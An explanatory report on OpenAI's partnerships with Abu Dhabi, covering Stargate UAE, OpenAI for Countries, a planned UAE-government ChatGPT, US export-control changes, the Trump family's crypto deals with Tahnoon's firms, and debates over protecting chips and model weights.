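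Partners do not automatically get every model. In the security paper, OpenAI promises to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain locations. It also promises that nobody will get access to the models themselves without its direct approval. That promise matters in Abu Dhabi because G42 builds the cluster and probably owns the machines the models will run on.

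OpenAI first aimed for ten projects. By January 2026 eleven countries had signed up, according to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ, and Chile followed in November. The deals differ, and many have little to do with data centres. In January 2026 George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the programme, announced an expansion into education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and help for start-ups. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists the UAE among the first education partners, along with Estonia, Greece, Jordan and others.

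| Country | Plan | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 GW of data centres, 200 MW of it in 2026 | Under construction |
| Norway | 230 MW, with 100,000 processors by the end of 2026 | OpenAI pulled back by April and Microsoft took over |
| United Kingdom | Up to 8,000 processors in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused by April |
| Estonia | ChatGPT for students, adapted to the local curriculum | In a pilot as of February |
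| Chile | AI training for civil servants and help for start-ups | Non-binding memorandum, signed in November |

The two European data-centre projects, in Britain and Norway, stalled within a few days of each other. Structure Research's *OpenAI suspends Stargate UK, Norway projects; Microsoft steps in on one* (2026) describes both as paused. OpenAI appears closer to having abandoned the Norwegian one, since Microsoft was taking over the deal, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026). OpenAI was not the builder in either country. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker were to own the Norwegian site, with OpenAI as a first customer. In Britain, OpenAI had committed only to "explore" using Nscale's processors, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*.

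OpenAI's role in Abu Dhabi is similar, and it is not publicly known how firmly it has committed to pay for the cluster. The difference is that G42 is backed by a state that wants the data centres whether or not OpenAI fills them.

Chile's agreement shows how far the programme has moved from its first offer. It specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). The US government is still involved through a Commerce Department export programme in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". By late 2026 OpenAI for Countries had exceeded its target number of partners, but no data centre built under it was known to be running.

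### ChatGPT in the UAE

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it promised that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", with people across the country able to use OpenAI's technology. People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so this is best read as a general promise to spread its use in government, schools and businesses. Some news reports claimed that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for free, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Plus nor a free subscription, and there is no sign that residents ever received one.

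OpenAI was working with G42 on a more substantial project, a separate version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, according to Albergotti (2026) in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model because training a new one would cost too much.

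Everyone else in the UAE was to keep the global version, except where Emirati law prohibits content. In those cases OpenAI planned to follow the law and tell users it was doing so.

On the day Albergotti's story appeared, OpenAI published its rules for local versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). They allow changes to language and tone but not to "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit information, each affected answer must state what kind is missing and why, and must also flag anything added. A chatbot that followed these rules could refuse to discuss a banned subject, but it could not take the monarchy's side without disclosing it.

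Those promises may not cover the government's version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, applies them to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A chatbot that G42 helps to build for officials might fall outside that category. OpenAI's bans on using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation apply everywhere, but a model could favour the government's point of view without clearly breaking any of them. OpenAI has therefore accepted legal content limits in the UAE in principle. It is not publicly known whether the government's version was ever finished or what it refuses to discuss.

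### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Altman was in Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements, with the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, looking on. The agreements cover the use of OpenAI's models, which makes Abu Dhabi a customer as well as an investor and a builder.

Abu Dhabi has already been converting some of its policies and regulations into a machine-readable form so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The first pilot, with the emirate's food safety authority, covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. That should make mistakes easier to catch if officials check the rule instead of just approving what the system suggests.

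The pilot runs on chips in UAE data centres, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. OpenAI's models were running inside the country by November 2026, but this is not evidence that Stargate UAE had opened, because a pilot in one agency needs only a tiny fraction of 200 MW, which other data centres in the UAE could supply.

Under the second agreement, Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks, with help from Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. Mubadala helped found MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI, so OpenAI's models could be assessing investments that affect OpenAI or its competitors.

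Inception42 also signed a five-year contract with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, and to work with OpenAI on AI products for large UAE organisations. G42 will therefore help sell OpenAI's models as well as host them. The fourth agreement covers energy. Altman predicted that AI "is going to transform the economics" of that industry.

Four days after the signing, OpenAI received the first money from its autumn funding round. No public evidence connects the contracts to the investment, but OpenAI was negotiating with Abu Dhabi as both a customer and a source of money in the same few weeks.

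## The cases for and against the Gulf ties

Most of the public argument over these ties is about G42 and the chips it may buy. OpenAI is discussed mainly as the company that will use those chips, so both sides have said more about Stargate UAE than about MGX's shares.

### What supporters argue

Abu Dhabi offers OpenAI spare electricity and investors who will fund data centres years before the centres earn anything, both of which are scarce in the United States. OpenAI also makes a political case in its announcement of Stargate UAE, where it presents the project as a way to strengthen American infrastructure while "helping allies gain access to transformative AI responsibly and securely".

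The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology before China can offer its own. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly argued that the agreement would "help ensure the global AI ecosystem will be built with American chips", according to The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in July 2025 that he knew the Gulf states would honour their security agreement, The National (2025) reported. Biden's officials had accepted part of this reasoning. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had pushed out the Chinese company Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

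In July 2026 the administration went much further when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries that includes Britain and Australia. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the Iran war. According to the law firm Steptoe, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. MGX has no such approval, though its licence applications for chips and servers get favourable treatment. For now, G42 does not need the further licences that Stargate UAE would otherwise have required. The US government has therefore given up control over each large shipment to G42, but it can let the approval lapse.

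The UAE wants its economy to depend less on oil. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export business and estimated that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes noted that G42 named no foreign customers and forecast no export revenue when it announced the campus, so the export business is still an ambition. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial that Abu Dhabi's The National published the day after OpenAI's November agreements, is more confident. It argues that "advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another".

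### What critics fear

Security critics worry that chips or AI models will reach China through the UAE. A group of Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, called the Gulf deals and the repeal of Biden's chip caps "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025). Republican lawmakers had raised the same concern in July 2024, according to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025). Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urged Trump not to give up American leverage too soon.

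The July 2026 rule intensified the dispute. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 5 August, Warren wrote that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. She cited a Politico report that the White House had gone ahead despite warnings from Commerce Department staff that the technology could end up in China. She overstated G42's exemption when she wrote that the company would get chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology" without a licence. By Steptoe's account, the exemption covers only advanced computing items.

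Other objections concern power. Adamson wrote that the UAE is an authoritarian state "with a record of using technology to spy on its citizens". Its government would be host, investor and customer to OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, which describes its programme for governments as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI can defend that phrase as a description of the United States, whose export rules govern the chips, but it is much harder to defend as a description of the UAE government, which will have the chips on its territory.

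### The Trump family's business with Tahnoon

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49 per cent stake. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and the company then confirmed it to Weiss (2026) of Fortune. About $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats covered in IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) on 24 June. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

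In a second deal, which World Liberty announced in May 2025, MGX would use World Liberty's new stablecoin, a crypto token worth one dollar, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin holds dollars to back the tokens and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats quote.

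The Democrats list ten decisions since then that helped the UAE, including the repeal of the chip caps, the licence for 35,000 chips and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder. They conclude that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The evidence supports little more than that, because several of the decisions had other backers or beneficiaries. The caps had applied to many countries, for example, and Nvidia and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser rules. The July 2026 upgrade, which came after the report, followed months of Iranian attacks on the UAE during an American war.

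Trump has repeatedly denied any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Wachsman, a World Liberty spokesman, defended the deal as the best one for the company. But a conflict of interest does not require a bribe, and the president's family took money from a man whose company needed the administration's permission to buy chips. Nobody has shown that the administration gave that permission in exchange for the money.

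Official records could settle that. In August 2026 two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he had ever discussed the UAE's export status with World Liberty or Trump's relatives. According to their letter, published by Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), an under secretary had already testified that he had not, but did not say whether Lutnick had. The dispute was still going on in late November, when IBTimes UK published *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

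None of the ten decisions the Democrats cite was OpenAI's, but its cluster in Abu Dhabi benefits from some of them. A later administration that considered G42's approval tainted could withdraw it.

### Does access to chips bind the UAE to the United States?

G42's conduct is the best evidence. In December 2023 Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers because "we cannot work with both sides," Fortune (2023) reported. According to Newman, he promised in February 2024 to reduce G42's presence in China to satisfy Washington. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 two months later.

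G42 appears to have kept its promise about hardware. According to Adamson, it reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese equipment from its data centres. This closed off one way for China to spy on them. Adamson also found that G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees. The transfer did little to stop Emirati money from financing Chinese technology.

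The most serious allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The think tank FDD argued in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the news should slow AI exports to the Gulf. If the report is right, it shows why Washington wanted a promise from G42, but it does not show that G42 broke that promise, which came later.

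The rest of the Emirati state has not cut itself off from China. TAMM, a government services platform, relied on cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. In February 2025, a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials went to China to discuss investments, including some in emerging technologies. A few months earlier, an Emirati assistant minister had said that the countries best able to navigate the rivalry between the United States and China "get the most out of the opportunities". Adamson seems right to read this as hedging.

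Sacks answered the critics in March 2026 by arguing that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). The argument is weak because Iran was attacking Gulf states that host American forces and had no need to check who rented their computers. The war is better evidence that the UAE depends on American protection, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments.

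Supporters also warn that China will supply the Gulf if the United States refuses. ChinaTalk replied that China had an acute shortage of AI chips, so every chip it sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. That argument weakens as China produces more chips.

A fair critic should be reassured if an audit shows that Lunate has sold its Chinese technology holdings and that no company linked to China's military is using G42's computers. Proof that G42 passed controlled technology to China after February 2024 should change a supporter's mind. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked the Commerce Department to say by 2 September 2026 which changes in the UAE's conduct had justified the upgrade.

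### Can chips and model weights be protected in Abu Dhabi?

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with diverting American AI chips to China, and alleged that "massive quantities of servers" had got there. The case casts doubt on the argument by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, that smuggling is harder than people imagine because AI servers come in racks that weigh tonnes. The charges do not concern Stargate UAE. Smugglers can divert servers before anyone installs them, and chips in a famous data centre with American operators are easier to count than chips passing through a chain of resellers.

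A Chinese customer could also rent the chips from abroad without moving them, so checking who uses the chips matters at least as much as physically securing them. When the two governments unveiled the campus, they reserved it for American cloud companies and approved providers. But Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) pointed out the next day that the Gulf deals came with few details about who could use the chips and for what.

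Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to protect. Anyone who copies them can run the model without OpenAI. Copying leaves the originals in place, so an inspector who counts equipment would find nothing missing. A data centre has to hold a model's weights to answer users' questions. OpenAI's models were already running in the UAE by November 2026, so some of its weights were presumably there.

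OpenAI has promised that nobody will get access to its models without its approval. That rules out handing them to G42, but it would not stop a spy from stealing them. Warren's letter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that China, according to intercepted communications, wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. The report does not establish that China succeeded.

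In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that a secure deal would need large data centres to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on AI systems, use no networking equipment from blacklisted Chinese companies and regularly report where their chips are. They argued that the strongest sanction is to cut off future supplies, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. Cutting off supplies would punish the misuse of chips fairly well, but it would not recover a stolen model.

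Both researchers, then at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, preferred American companies to be in charge. Stargate UAE only partly meets that preference, since American companies are to run it but G42 probably owns the machines. Independent inspectors could settle much of the dispute by matching the installed chips to export records and by trying to steal a model's weights from the site. Critics would have less reason to oppose the cluster if repeated theft attempts failed, but OpenAI should keep its most capable models out of Abu Dhabi if one succeeded.

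### Can Abu Dhabi influence OpenAI's decisions?

MGX probably owns less than 1 per cent of OpenAI and has no publicly known board seat, so any influence would have to come from money and contracts OpenAI still wants. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a $20 billion to $30 billion funding round when Altman signed the four agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Altman has also handled the relationship personally, travelling to Dubai in October 2023 to broker the first partnership with G42, according to The Wire China's investigation of G42 and Peng Xiao.

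The dependence is mutual, since G42 needs American chips and wants OpenAI's models. MGX also has money in OpenAI's competitors, so it has less reason to fight over any one company's policies. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE are small compared with the 4.5 GW that OpenAI has arranged with Oracle in the United States. Losing the UAE capacity would disrupt service in the region more than it would threaten OpenAI.

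Adamson, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe no case in which Abu Dhabi changed an OpenAI decision, and neither do the two congressional letters of August 2026. These sources are about export policy, though, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that none occurred. The closest known examples are the planned chatbot for the UAE government and OpenAI's acceptance of local content law. Both concern what OpenAI sells in the UAE, and any government can set terms for products sold in its country. The lower share price in autumn 2026 resulted from ordinary bargaining by investors.

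It would be far more serious if OpenAI changed ChatGPT for everyone, weakened a safety rule or turned away a customer because Abu Dhabi had asked. Internal messages or sworn testimony showing this would prove the critics right. Supporters cannot prove their case as clearly, because managers may, without being asked, avoid decisions they expect a large investor to dislike. Supporters could still point to an example of OpenAI refusing Abu Dhabi something important and keeping its funding. OpenAI could also publish MGX's shareholder rights and the main terms of the Stargate UAE contract, which would show what Abu Dhabi is entitled to demand.

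### Would America have built the same capacity?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that badly designed deals could "offshore a growing U.S. industry". According to Just Security, an unnamed Trump administration official suggested that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE. That looks less likely if the UAE splits up the campus, which would make it less suitable for training.

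Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also offered a yardstick, measured in H100s, an older Nvidia chip. A Gulf company that acquired more than about 400,000 of them within two years would be on its way to a data centre fit for training the most advanced models. They counted the GB200, a newer chip, as about 2.5 H100s. If the GB300 is at least as fast, G42's 2025 licence was worth at least

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100s,

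which is well below the threshold. But the preliminary agreement of May 2025 would have given G42 100,000 chips a year. Two years of that would come to

2 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 500,000 H100s.

The threshold dates from 2025. The largest American clusters have grown since, so passing it would be less alarming now than it sounded then.

Whether exporting those chips holds back American data centres depends on what is in short supply. If it is chips, those that Nvidia sends to Abu Dhabi delay data centres in places such as Texas. If it is electricity or money, Abu Dhabi adds capacity that the United States would not have had. Some evidence supports the second view. American builders were struggling to find power, lenders had refused to finance OpenAI's own data centres, and G42 is paying for most of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

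The UAE's investment in American sites should count in the deal's favour only if it would not have happened anyway. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cautioned that such pledges often include projects already under way. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote in March 2026 that the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge was on track, but readers cannot tell from the total which projects are new.

The first gigawatt probably adds more capacity than it takes from the United States, though Nvidia's delivery records could overturn that judgement. The critics would be right about offshoring if chips went to G42 while American sites with power and financing stood idle for lack of them, and the supporters would be right if chips sat in American warehouses because there was no electricity to run them.
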